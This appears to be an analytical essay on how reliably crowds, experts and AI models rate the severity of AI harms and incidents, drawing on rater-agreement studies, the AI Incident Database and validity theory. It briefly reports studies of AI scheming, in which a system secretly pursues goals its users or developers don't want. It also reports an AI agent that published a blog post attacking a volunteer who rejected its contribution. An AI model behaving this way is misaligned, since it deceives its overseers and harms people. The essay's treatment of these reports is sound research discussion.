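An expert who rates harm on Saeri and colleagues' severity scale partly accepts its designers' values about how deaths compare with financial losses. To compare very different harms, the scale treats more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in losses as equally catastrophic. At those thresholds, one death corresponds to $100,000. Two levels lower, "substantial" harm means 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty. Few people would say that a life is worth less in a larger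 disaster. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equivalent, and say they used the best scale they could find.

The scale also affects whose harm experts can rate. It had no category for harm to AI systems or animals, so when Saeri and colleagues asked about risks to AI welfare, experts had to adapt the category for human rights. Several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than their view of the risk's importance. The researchers left this risk out of their main comparison.

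Asking about risk and usefulness in separate questions doesn't guarantee that raters judge them separately either. Brauner and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to see useful technologies as safer and risky ones as less useful, though a technology can be both useful and dangerous. Raters may start from a general feeling about a technology and adjust their factual estimates to fit it. Experts could do the same, and those with careers in AI have some incentive to.

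Still, asking separate questions seems clearly better than asking for one score. The underwriter study offers some indirect support. Experts were much closer to the death statistics than laypeople when Slovic and his colleagues asked about "risk", but the two groups performed almost equally well when Wright and colleagues asked about frequencies. The studies used different experts and hazards, so the wording may not explain the whole difference, but an ambiguous question could have caused much of the original gap.

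For a chatbot's medical answer, the separation might work like this:

1. A pharmacist establishes what could happen to someone who follows the advice, how likely it is, and which patients are most at risk.
2. Patients read that description and rate how bad the outcome would be for them.
3. The researchers publish both sets of ratings, along with any rule they use to combine them.

The patients in step 2 don't need to know whether two drugs interact, because the pharmacist has already told them. But the method relies on the pharmacist's description, which could make a side effect sound trivial or terrible. Researchers could test for this by giving different patients different wordings of the same facts.

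### When groups of laypeople disagree

An average over all laypeople can hide as much disagreement as an average over all experts. DICES, the collection of chatbot conversations mentioned earlier, contains safety ratings of the same conversations from large and varied groups of people. It includes every individual rating, along with the rater's gender, age group and ethnic group. Researchers can therefore check whether a conversation that seems safe on average seems unsafe to a particular group.

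Suppose 100 people rate a conversation in which a chatbot jokes about an ethnic minority. Ten belong to that minority, and eight of them call the joke unsafe, compared with nine of the other 90. Only 17 of the 100 call it unsafe, so a majority vote labels it safe. Recruiting 1,000 raters in the same proportions would give the same label with more apparent certainty.

The minority raters may know something that the others don't, such as the history of a slur. In that case the joke is a hidden harm and they are the experts on it. Or everyone may understand the joke equally well but disagree about how much it matters. Asking raters a separate factual question, such as whether the joke repeats a known slur, would help to tell these cases apart. If the others change their rating once they learn about the slur, they lacked knowledge. If they don't, someone has to decide how much weight to give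 the minority's view, and a vote of 90 to ten is a poor way to decide that.

Ratings from small groups are noisy, however. When eight out of ten minority raters call the joke unsafe, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole group who would agree runs from about 49% to 94%. A researcher who compares many groups on hundreds of conversations will also find some large differences by chance. People in the same group don't necessarily agree, either. In Mishra and colleagues' study of AI-generated images, the gaps between ethnic groups were small even for bias, where we might expect them to be largest. Raters' ethnic group is at best a rough guide to what they know or value, so it is better to ask directly about relevant experience, such as whether they have ever been the target of such a joke.

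## How well can people rate the severity of AI incidents?

Raters can read a chatbot's answer in full, but they usually have to judge an AI incident from news articles, which may leave out what the AI system did, how many people it affected or whether they recovered.

People who monitor AI still want severity scores, because a count of incidents gives a wrongly suspended account the same weight as a death. Of the 44 AI risk and safety professionals surveyed for *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 28 gave the highest possible rating to the need for better ways to estimate severity.

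### From a news article to a severity score

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms and near misses involving AI. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, explain how its editors work. Suppose a man takes Paxlovid with verapamil because a chatbot told him the two don't interact. He faints and breaks a hip, and a local newspaper reports it. The article could lead to a severity score as follows:

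1. A reader submits the article through an online form, with its web address, date and full text.
2. An editor searches the database for the same event. If a record exists, the article becomes one more report attached to it.
3. If the event is new, the editor checks that it is a specific event involving an AI system, that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the system, and that it goes beyond ordinary inconvenience. At least one source has to support the essential facts.
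4. The editor writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, and records who built the system, who used it and who suffered harm.
5. A separate project, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, runs the reports through an AI model, which classifies the incident and scores its severity.

ChatGPT's original answer about the two drugs would not normally qualify, because pharmacists asked the question as a test and no patient relied on the answer. A near miss can qualify if something outside the AI system prevented the harm, for example when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice.

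The database includes allegations without any judgement on whether they are true, and its threshold for harm is low. A court filing that lawyers later corrected can meet it. Editors judge whether the harm crosses that threshold, but none of the fields they fill in records its severity.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version of the tool, which called an AI model twice for each incident. The first call summarised the reports and listed the harms. The second scored the severity of the listed harms in ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and invasion of privacy. It was not given the original reports, because journalists' commentary had led to wrong scores. Withholding the reports seems sensible, and human raters might benefit from it too. But the second call can't score a harm that the first one missed.

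### Reporters, editors and raters

Members of the public supply the articles for such a database, editors decide what counts as an incident, and an AI model rates the severity. Nobody averages many people's opinions about the same incident, so the severity scores don't draw on the wisdom of crowds, even though the database could be described as "crowd-sourced".

The group of reporters is also small. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, about 40 each, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors had made the rest. Most contributors come across an article and send it in. If ten people submit ten articles about the man's fall, the database has ten reports of one event, and several of the articles may repeat the same original story. The number of reports shows how much attention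 the fall received, which is a poor guide to how bad it was.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses AI models to sort clusters of articles from a news service, and takes no public submissions. By the time of the framework paper, it listed 9,218 incidents, compared with 1,460 in the AI Incident Database, though many of the monitor's entries are duplicates or general stories about a trend.

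Reporters' lack of knowledge can still affect the results because it helps determine which incidents get rated. The framework paper describes a series of filters. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it to an AI system and record it, and the record then has to reach someone who reports it. If the man's doctor attributes his fall to old age and nobody asks about the chatbot, there is no incident for a crowd or an expert to rate.

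Shocking chatbot messages that spread online are likely to pass all the filters. As an example of an incident that probably won't, the paper gives a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. Atherton and McGregor likewise warn that the database probably over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news.

The UK's Yellow Card scheme lets patients as well as health professionals report suspected reactions to medicines. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) cites it as a precedent for collecting reports that nobody can fully verify individually but that are useful together.

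The comparison supports having the public report incidents, which is different from having them rate severity. A patient who faints knows how bad the fall and the following weeks were, but may not know whether an interaction between two drugs caused it. A doctor is more likely to recognise the interaction, but may never hear about the weeks at home. An anonymous crowd worker who reads about the case later lacks both the patient's experience and the doctor's expertise.

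### How closely do raters agree?

At least three projects have measured how closely people agree when they classify or rate incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers rated the severity of ten incidents and assigned each a risk level under the EU's AI Act. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had two experts score posts on the social network X for evidence of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its users or developers don't want. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, small panels decided whether incidents matched a precise question.

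| Project | Human raters | What they judged | Agreement between people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 2 with backgrounds in AI research | Severity of 10 types of harm in 10 incidents | 0.31 (weighted) |
| MIT | The same 2 | EU risk level of the 10 incidents | 0.56 (weighted) |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 2 experts | Evidence of scheming in 52 posts | 0.70 (weighted) |
| Classification framework | 3 | Whether incidents match a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles | 0.56 |
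| Classification framework | 4 | Whether incidents match a question about AI chatbots | 0.68 |

The figure of 0.31 is the only one in the table that concerns severity, and it is the lowest. None of the three projects compared laypeople's average severity ratings with those of specialists in the fields where the incidents occurred, so none supports replacing experts with a crowd. MIT's reviewers knew about AI, but that doesn't necessarily help in judging a medical injury or a financial loss.

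Two reviewers can give exactly the same rating most of the time and still have a weighted kappa of only 0.31. Most of the ten types of harm presumably don't apply to any given incident, so many of the 100 ratings were probably zeros. Suppose, as an invented example, that both reviewers give 0 on 80 of the ratings and 3 on five, and that on the other 15 one gives 3 and the other gives 0. They agree exactly on 85% of the ratings, and their weighted kappa is 0.31, but they agree on only five of the 20 ratings where at least one of them saw harm.

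This may help explain why Mylius's earlier spot-checks seemed more reassuring. They suggested that the AI tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. Since human reviewers disagree with each other, it is also unclear how many of those differences were the tool's mistakes.

### When two reviewers set the standard

After rating the incidents separately, MIT's two reviewers discussed their disagreements and settled on joint ratings. MIT then measured how well eight AI models agreed with the joint ratings, and used the reviewers' original agreement with each other as the level the models had to reach. On severity, several models reached that level straight away.

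Low agreement between experts makes MIT's standard easier to meet, and comparing the model with joint ratings makes it easier still. A joint rating should contain less random error than one reviewer's rating, so it should be easier to agree with. If we treat kappa as a correlation and assume that the joint ratings were about as good as an average of two independent ones, a third reviewer of the same quality would agree with them at about 0.38. A model that scored 0.31 would therefore meet MIT's standard but be a worse rater than either reviewer.

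The results also give some reason to doubt that the severity standard was hard to beat. Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models, was among the three that beat it most clearly. Yet when MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Haiku was the least consistent, giving the same answer only 69% of the time on average across all the classifications.

The EU risk levels were harder for the models. Four of the eight agreed with the joint ratings less than chance would predict. MIT had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' reasoning, especially where they disagreed with the reviewers, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every classification. But MIT developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. MIT plans to hold back some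 human-reviewed incidents to test whether it does.

The study covers only ten incidents, so a different result on one of them changes the rate of exact agreement by ten percentage points. MIT acknowledges this and calls the study a pilot. The 100 severity ratings add less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from the same ten incidents and a reviewer who misunderstands one incident may get several of its ratings wrong.

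Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared AI models with human raters in much the same way. Their two experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' consensus at 0.77, which they describe as exceeding human agreement. By the same calculation as before, a third, equally good expert would be expected to agree with the consensus at about 0.76. The model was therefore roughly as good as another expert, which is still a strong result.

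The higher human agreement in this study doesn't mean that people are good at rating severity. The experts judged how convincing the evidence of scheming was, and didn't check the AI model's separate score for the harm caused. The researchers also chose the 52 posts to include both clear examples of various behaviours and posts with no sign of them, and such a wide range tends to raise kappa.

Even when raters agree well, a small difference in strictness can greatly change how many incidents they count. From 183,420 posts that passed an initial screening, the researchers identified 698 separate incidents that scored at least 5 out of 9. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5. A rater who was one point stricter throughout would have ranked the posts in the same order but counted only 182 incidents.

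The classification framework's comparison is fairer in one respect, because it compared how well the model agreed with individual people to how well those people agreed with each other. Agreement between the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each person averaged 0.69 on autonomous vehicles and 0.81 on chatbots, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 between people. On chatbots, one person's labels matched the model's perfectly, and the researchers suspect that this person may have seen the model's answers. Without that pair, the model's chatbot average falls to about 0.75. Because so few people rated the incidents, the researchers call the exercise a sanity check and draw no firm conclusion from it.

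Raters had trouble agreeing even on some of the facts of the chatbot incidents. Their agreement was only 0.51 on whether an incident involved the right kind of subject, such as a particular group of users, but 0.87 on whether the harmful event in question had taken place. They also recorded severity, but the paper reports agreement only for the factual questions.

Raters can agree even less when a harm is imagined. In 2024, seven people with experience in responsible AI rated 989 harms that technology workers, often with an AI tool's help, had imagined for products such as an email summariser and a maths tutor. Three of the seven rated each harm on a four-point scale. Their average weighted kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. With no facts to constrain them, each rater has to invent the details of an imagined harm. Raters also have to fill in details when a news report is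 thin, though fewer of them.

### What the article leaves out

Mylius traced some of the widest gaps between the AI tool's scores and human scores to reports that were inconsistent or short of detail. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, argue that some uncertainty about incidents is unavoidable. Editors rarely know how an AI system was built or configured, and even its developer may not have kept the relevant logs. Nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the system.

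Raters have to decide how to handle missing facts, and research teams give them different rules. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents by the kind of harm and who suffered it. When a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down. The report didn't establish whether this was the wrong decision, so Li and colleagues assumed it was and treated it as seriously harmful to the user.

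MIT's reviewers, by contrast, had to rely only on the evidence in the reports, so they might give the same incident a low score. Assuming the worst is reasonable when looking for dangers to prevent, while sticking to the evidence is better for counting harm that has happened. But if two people rate the same report under different rules, we can't tell from their disagreement which of them understands the subject better.

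The number of people affected can be even less certain. The classification framework paper estimated how many conversations US users had in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. An AI model found 12 matching records in the AI Incident Database and put the total between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the records were about individual people, and nearly all of the estimated conversations came from two records that described broad patterns. The researchers estimated the true number at about 4 million, using OpenAI's published figures and assuming that other companies' chatbots behave similarly.

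A severity score for such a record depends mostly on which number the rater has in mind. A rater who pictures one teenager may give a very different score from one who pictures 100,000 conversations, even if both have the same values and the same knowledge of mental health.

Editors also influence severity ratings when they decide where one incident ends and another begins. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many families fell into serious financial trouble, and many children went into foster care. As one incident, the scandal would presumably receive some of the highest severity scores in the database. If each family had its own record, the same facts would produce many incidents, each less severe. Raters could agree perfectly on the scores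 for either version without noticing that those scores depended on the editors' choice.

People also disagree about less tangible harms, such as discrimination. Paeth and colleagues describe a classification scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that separates these harms from observable injuries and losses. Its designers repeatedly revised the definitions, examples and instructions. This reduced disagreement among the people applying the scheme but didn't eliminate it, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differed.

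### Agreeing about the text

Because experts and laypeople usually read the same incomplete articles, they can agree and both be wrong about the event. Suppose the first article about the man who fainted reports that he is "recovering in hospital". Twenty laypeople and three pharmacists read it, and nearly all of them rate the physical harm 2 out of 5. A year later, a court filing shows that he never walked unaided again. A study based on the first article would have found excellent agreement between the crowd and the experts, even though both had underrated the harm.

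A doctor who treats older patients might have given a higher score from the start, knowing that many people don't fully recover from a broken hip. So expertise can partly make up for a thin report. An expert may also know where to find missing facts, such as in a regulator's files. MIT told its reviewers not to use outside information or anything they already knew about the incidents. This kept the comparison fair to AI models that saw only the reports, but it also removed one of the main advantages an expert would have in practice.

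The physicians who rated harm for *First, do NOHARM* had much more detailed cases than press reports provide. If they had read newspaper accounts with no doses or test results, they would probably have agreed less. Or they might have agreed just as much because they all made the same assumptions, which would be harder to detect. The high agreement in that study therefore doesn't show how well doctors could rate AI incidents from press reports.

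The AI Incident Database often attaches several reports to one incident, so researchers could use it to test how much severity ratings depend on the text people read. Laypeople and experts could rate an incident from the earliest article, then again after reading all the reports, including any court documents. If both groups changed their scores a lot, their original agreement would have been mostly about the article rather than the incident.

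Two changes to the scores themselves might help. One is to label each harm as "known" or "potential". Paeth and colleagues also describe a scheme for classifying the causes of AI failures that labels its judgements this way and stores the passage from the report that supports each one. In a severity score, the man's broken hip would be a known harm, and injuries to other people who received the same advice would be a potential harm. A crowd worker can check whether an article mentions a broken hip, but it takes a pharmacist to estimate how many other patients the advice could injure.

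The other change is to rank harms instead of giving them numbers. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* that numerical severity scores are often arbitrary or inconsistent, and that rankings avoid false precision. A ranking doesn't imply that a 4 is exactly twice as bad as a 2, which nobody can show, but it doesn't supply missing facts either. A rater who doesn't know whether the man recovered can't tell whether to rank his injury above or below someone else's broken wrist.

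### The worst incidents are rare

The most severe incidents matter most, and the existing studies contain few of them. MIT chose its ten incidents to cover different topics, such as discrimination and malicious use, not different levels of severity. If 5% of incidents involved the gravest kind of harm, a random sample of ten would have a 60% chance of containing none. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only one incident that scored 8 out of 9 and none that scored 9. (In that one, an AI agent whose contribution to a software project had been rejected published a blog post attacking the volunteer responsible.)

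Laypeople might do well on some of the worst cases, because an incident in which many people die may be easy to recognise as severe. They would probably do worse when the severity depends on what could have happened. For example, a near miss at a chemical plant may sound minor in a newspaper, and perhaps only a chemical engineer would realise that it could have killed hundreds. To test this, researchers would have to deliberately select a sample with many severe incidents and near misses.

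### Can incident records show whether experts are right?

If experts and laypeople can make the same mistakes, it would help to check both against what actually happens. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares expert opinion with incident records. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the most important risks in applications built on language models. About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks for importance. Lambros and Wilson ranked the same risks by how often they appeared in 6,639 incident records, after correcting for errors made by the AI models that had sorted the records.

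The two rankings barely agreed. Weighted kappa was 0.20 on the 17 risks that the records could measure, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with anything from no agreement to moderate agreement.

| Risk | Rank by expert vote | Rank by incident records |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (smuggling in instructions that hijack a model) | 1 | 12 |
| Persistent memory poisoning (planting false information in a system's stored memory) | 4 | 16 |
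| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |

The experts may have had good reasons for their choices. Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection rarely appears in the records because developers defend against it, and that memory poisoning is too new to have produced many records. Misinformation ranks high partly because one of the sources contains many news stories about deepfakes, which often don't involve a weakness in a language model.

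Lambros and Wilson nevertheless call the expert ranking "robust", because using four other AI models didn't change the results. But those tests concerned the ranking by incidents. They show that the choice of model probably didn't cause the disagreement, but not that the experts were right. OWASP's published list depends mainly on the experts' judgement, because it gives their vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter.

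The comparison can't show whether experts judge severity well, because neither ranking measures severity. The experts rated importance, which presumably includes how much damage an attack could do and how hard it is to prevent, while the records measure how often something gets reported. A flaw that could shut down a hospital may deserve the top rank even if no database contains an example of it.

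## What would a study have to show before crowd ratings could replace experts?

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers health questions, and pharmacists check its answers for danger. The company wants twenty online workers to rate each answer instead. Before it switches, it needs a study that measures how many dangerous answers to its users' real questions the workers would miss. A study showing high agreement between the workers and the pharmacists wouldn't be enough.

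### Validating a use

Psychologists who design exams and aptitude tests have long dealt with a similar problem. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from test scores and the actions they take, not of the test itself. A simple correlation with some criterion can't establish validity, and new evidence is needed to show whether the conclusions hold for other people or settings.

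On this view, whether crowd ratings are valid depends on what they are used for. The same workers might be good at judging which of two chatbots is more polite but bad at deciding which drug advice is safe to release.

Messick also described two ways scores go wrong, and both can affect crowd ratings of harm. Scores can leave out part of what they are meant to measure, as when workers' ratings don't reflect drug interactions. They can also reflect something irrelevant, as when workers rate an answer as safer because it sounds confident.

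Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, is the standard source for the argument-based account of validity. Researchers who follow it write out every step from the scores to the decision and then look for evidence on each. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, names four steps and recommends concentrating on the most questionable assumptions. For the company's crowd, the steps might look like this:

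| Step | What the company has to assume | How a study could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Workers read the answers and use the scale as intended | Compare ratings of a sound answer with ratings of a copy that contains a known error |
| Generalisation | Another twenty workers would give nearly the same average | Have a second crowd rate the same answers |
| Extrapolation | The averages track real danger in the answers users get, including specialist ones | Compare them with expert ratings, subject by subject |
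| Implications | Acting on the ratings has acceptable results | Weigh the cost of missed dangers against the cost of false alarms |

A high intraclass correlation for the crowd average supports generalisation, but it is no evidence for extrapolation.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this account to AI test sets and repeats Kane's comparison of the steps to the spans of a bridge, where one failure can be enough to undermine the conclusion. One example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. When other researchers rebuilt it by the same method, image-recognition models did 11% to 14% worse on the new version, but their ranking stayed the same. Conclusions about which model was better therefore carried over, but the accuracy figures didn't. Similarly, a crowd could easily be right about which chatbot is safer but wrong about how many answers are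 dangerous.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this broad use of "validity" merges the question of what scores mean with the question of whether a particular use of them is justified. The distinction is helpful here because workers' ratings might accurately reflect how dangerous answers look to the public and still be a poor basis for deciding which answers don't need a pharmacist's review. The company would need evidence on both questions, whether or not it calls both of them validity.

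### A design in eight steps

1. **State the use.** "Workers decide which answers a pharmacist never reads" is specific enough to test. "Workers rate safety" isn't.
2. **Sample items as they occur in use.** The researchers draw answers at random from real conversations, and keep the confusing ones.
3. **Add known hidden harms.** A random sample usually contains too few of them to measure how many the crowd misses.
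4. **Have several experts rate independently.** At least three pharmacists, with reference works open, rate each answer without seeing the crowd's ratings or each other's.
5. **Compare like with like.** The researchers compare one pharmacist with the others, and the crowd average with those same others. If the numbers differ, they correct for it with the averaging formulas.
6. **Fix the margin beforehand.** The margin should apply to missed harms, and the researchers can then run an equivalence or non-inferiority test. The alternative annotator test would also do, with a small allowance and extra weight on severe items.
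7. **Report errors by type and severity.** A single percentage could hide the fact that the crowd caught every insult and no overdoses.
8. **Repeat the study when something changes.** A new chatbot may make subtler mistakes, and new users may ask different questions.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) shows how to add hidden harms carefully, though its raters were AI models. Ghafouri started with 193 correct records of AI agents working with patient files and made 416 copies, each with one clinical error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped blood test. Each rater then assessed the faulty copies and the correct originals separately. The main measure was the share of faulty copies that a rater flagged minus the share of correct originals that it flagged.

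The subtraction matters because judges can flag many faulty records without being able to tell them from correct ones. Judges that saw only an agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct records and about the same share of the faulty ones. On the faulty records alone, they would seem to have caught more than half of the errors. A crowd that flags too readily could look accurate for the same reason, so every planted harm needs a matching harmless version. Different workers should rate the two versions, since anyone who saw both could look for the difference.

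Planted omissions are hard to make. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried to delete single facts from medical notes, and 44% of their attempts to completely remove a fact failed a check by AI models, usually because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A pharmacist should therefore check every planted harm before workers see it.

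Researchers can also look for naturally occurring harms, but they mustn't use the substitute rater's own scores to find them. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) checked an AI judge against three physicians. The first two sets of answers depended on the judge's labels and contained too few unsafe answers to estimate how many the judge missed. Afrasyab then picked 72 more answers, without looking at any judge's labels, from situations that tend to produce unsafe ones, such as questions with clinical details removed. The judge caught every answer the physicians considered unsafe, but it also flagged 45% of those they considered safe. Even if all 72 answers had been unsafe, catching them all would rule out only miss rates above about 4%.

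The pharmacists should rate the planted harms too, without knowing which ones were planted. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-written messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If the company's pharmacists did that badly, a crowd that missed half of the planted harms would do better.

### How many hidden harms does the study need?

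If a crowd's misses are independent, catching all 29 hidden harms in a test shows with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of such harms. A crowd that misses a share m of hidden harms has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of catching all n in a test, which is 4.7% when m = 10% and n = 29. Showing that the miss rate is under 1% takes 299 cases without a miss.

Doctors use a shortcut for this calculation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes it for surgeons who report operations without a single complication. If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, the upper 95% limit on the risk is about 3/n, which gives 1% for 299 cases and 10.3% for 29.

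A test with some misses can still succeed if it is larger:

| Misses in the test | Hidden harms needed to show a miss rate under 10% | Hidden harms needed to show a miss rate under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

The researchers have to choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the crowd passes would make passing too easy. A sample of 29 cases is a bare minimum. A crowd whose true miss rate for hidden harms is 5% has only a 23% chance of catching all 29, so a test that small would usually fail a crowd that meets the standard.

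The cases also have to differ from each other. If all 29 are versions of the Paxlovid and verapamil answer, workers who don't know about the interaction will miss every one, and workers who have just read about it may catch every one. The 29 cases then count as closer to one independent case than to 29. A company that wants to show a miss rate under 10% for each of five kinds of harm needs at least 29 cases of each, or 145 in total.

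If 5% of answers contain hidden harms, researchers need a random sample of about 580 answers to expect 29 harmful ones. A sample that size has only about an even chance of including at least 29, and they would need about 770 answers to be 95% sure of it. Experts must read every answer, so if three pharmacists each rate all 580, the study needs 1,740 expert ratings.

Planted harms make misses much easier to measure, but measuring false alarms still requires the random sample. In Ghafouri's study, 63% of the best judge's warnings would be real if 5% of records contained an error, but only 25% if 1% did. A test set full of planted harms would therefore make the warnings look far more trustworthy than they would be in use.

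### Setting the cut-off by what errors cost

Workers produce an average or a count of votes, and someone has to decide how high it must be before an answer counts as dangerous. Suppose twenty workers vote on each of 1,000 answers, of which 50 are harmful. In this invented example, the cost of sending one harmless answer to an expert is 1, and a missed harm costs either 5 or 100 times as much:

| Rule | Harms missed | Harmless answers sent to an expert | Agreement with experts | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
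|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag with 10 or more votes | 30 | 10 | 96.0% | 160 | 3,010 |
| Flag with 3 or more votes | 15 | 100 | 88.5% | 175 | 1,600 |
| Flag with 1 or more votes | 5 | 400 | 59.5% | 425 | 900 |
| Experts read everything | 0 | 950 | – | 950 | 950 |

The best cut-off for the same set of votes depends on how much harm a miss does. If a miss does fairly little harm, as might be true of rude jokes, requiring ten votes is best. If a miss could put someone in hospital, a single vote should be enough. A researcher who picked the cut-off that agrees best with experts would pick the worst one for medical advice.

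More generally, it makes sense to flag an answer when its probability of being harmful exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

This is about 17% when a miss costs 5 and 1% when it costs 100.

Five of the harmful answers received no votes at all, so no cut-off can catch them short of flagging everything. They also limit how much the crowd can save. Once a miss costs more than 110 false alarms, it is cheaper to have experts read every answer, even if the workers cost nothing. (The table assumes that experts never miss a harm, which flatters them.)

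It is better to calculate the cost over the whole range of plausible miss rates than to use only the upper limit from the previous test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit out of caution can be counterproductive. After a perfect score on 29 cases, the miss rate could be close to 10%, but it could also be far lower, and a company that always assumes 10% may pay for expert reading it doesn't need.

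### Does agreement on general content carry over?

The third premise of the substitution claim was that agreement on the tested items will hold for new ones. When the new items are of a different kind, this is the extrapolation step in Kane's framework. The premise looks weakest when the new items come from a specialist field.

Suppose workers agree with experts on 95% of 500 everyday chatbot answers. If none of those answers contains a dangerous drug interaction, the study provides no evidence of how often workers would miss one, and the upper limit on their miss rate stays at 100%. If ten answers contain one and the workers catch all ten, the upper limit falls only to 26%.

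A crowd that recognises insults in forum posts can probably recognise them in emails, because both tasks require the same ability. But recognising a dangerous drug combination or an insecure database query takes knowledge that isn't needed to rate everyday answers. Good results on everyday answers are therefore little reason to expect good results in pharmacology or computer security, though a study of either field could still find that crowds do well.

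Performance can vary widely even within one field. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had AI models repeat labelling work that experts had done in finance, law and biomedicine. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, matched the experts on 84.5% of items in one legal dataset and 44.5% in another. The two tasks differ in difficulty, which may explain much of the gap. Still, anyone who judged the model fit for legal work from the first dataset alone would have been badly wrong about the second.

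### Combining crowds and experts

The company can use both workers and pharmacists. The simplest way is for workers to read everything and pharmacists to review what the workers flag.

Suppose the workers flag 100 answers out of 1,000, and the pharmacists confirm that 30 of these are dangerous. The other 70 flags were false alarms, but the pharmacists have learned nothing about the 900 unflagged answers. Their records would be the same whether the crowd caught every dangerous answer or missed another 60, which would be two-thirds of the total. A company could run this system for years and learn of a dangerous answer the crowd missed only when a user got hurt.

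Random audits of unflagged answers solve this problem, but small audits don't prove much. If the pharmacists read 100 of the 900 unflagged answers and find nothing wrong, the 95% upper limit is still about 25 dangerous answers among the 900. The crowd could then have missed 25 out of 55, or 45%. If they read 300 and find nothing, the limit drops to seven, and the crowd could have missed seven out of 37, or 19%. The pharmacists can learn more from the same number of audits by sampling answers that mention a medicine at a higher rate, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the overall miss rate.

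A third option is to send specialist topics straight to experts and leave the rest to the crowd. Workers then only have to recognise that an answer is about medicine, which is much easier than recognising that it is dangerous. Abercrombie and Rieser thought crowds might be reliable enough for that. However, this would miss dangerous answers that don't look medical. A recipe for kale smoothies, for example, can be risky for someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin, because kale is rich in vitamin K, which counteracts the drug.

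For the health chatbot, the best arrangement is probably to use both workers and pharmacists. The pharmacists would read every answer about medicines, any other answer that workers flag, and a random sample of the rest. The company could also plant harmful answers among the workers' normal tasks to see whether their miss rate is rising, without waiting for an audit to find a real case. It would have to replace the planted answers regularly, or workers would learn to recognise them.

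### When the substitute is a language model

Many companies would now use a language model instead of a crowd. The same study design applies, but a model may well be able to identify the interaction between Paxlovid and verapamil, so it won't necessarily miss a harm that workers miss.

AI models have closely matched physicians on two tasks with narrow, explicit criteria. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes a model that sorted AI answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a panel of models reproduced physicians' judgement when checking facts in clinical summaries. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings but large differences between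 tasks, and concluded that models should complement experts, not replace them.

Agreement rates have the same weakness for models as for crowds, and the studies with planted errors are more revealing. These are some of Ghafouri's results when the judges could see the full record:

| Planted error | Caught by a rule-based program | Caught by a majority of six AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
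| Required blood test skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Test result or other value misreported | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types of error | 71% | 87% |

Despite the average of 87%, the judges had a serious weakness on misreported values. In nine of 40 verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, a judge noticed that a value contradicted the patient's record but still called the case safe.

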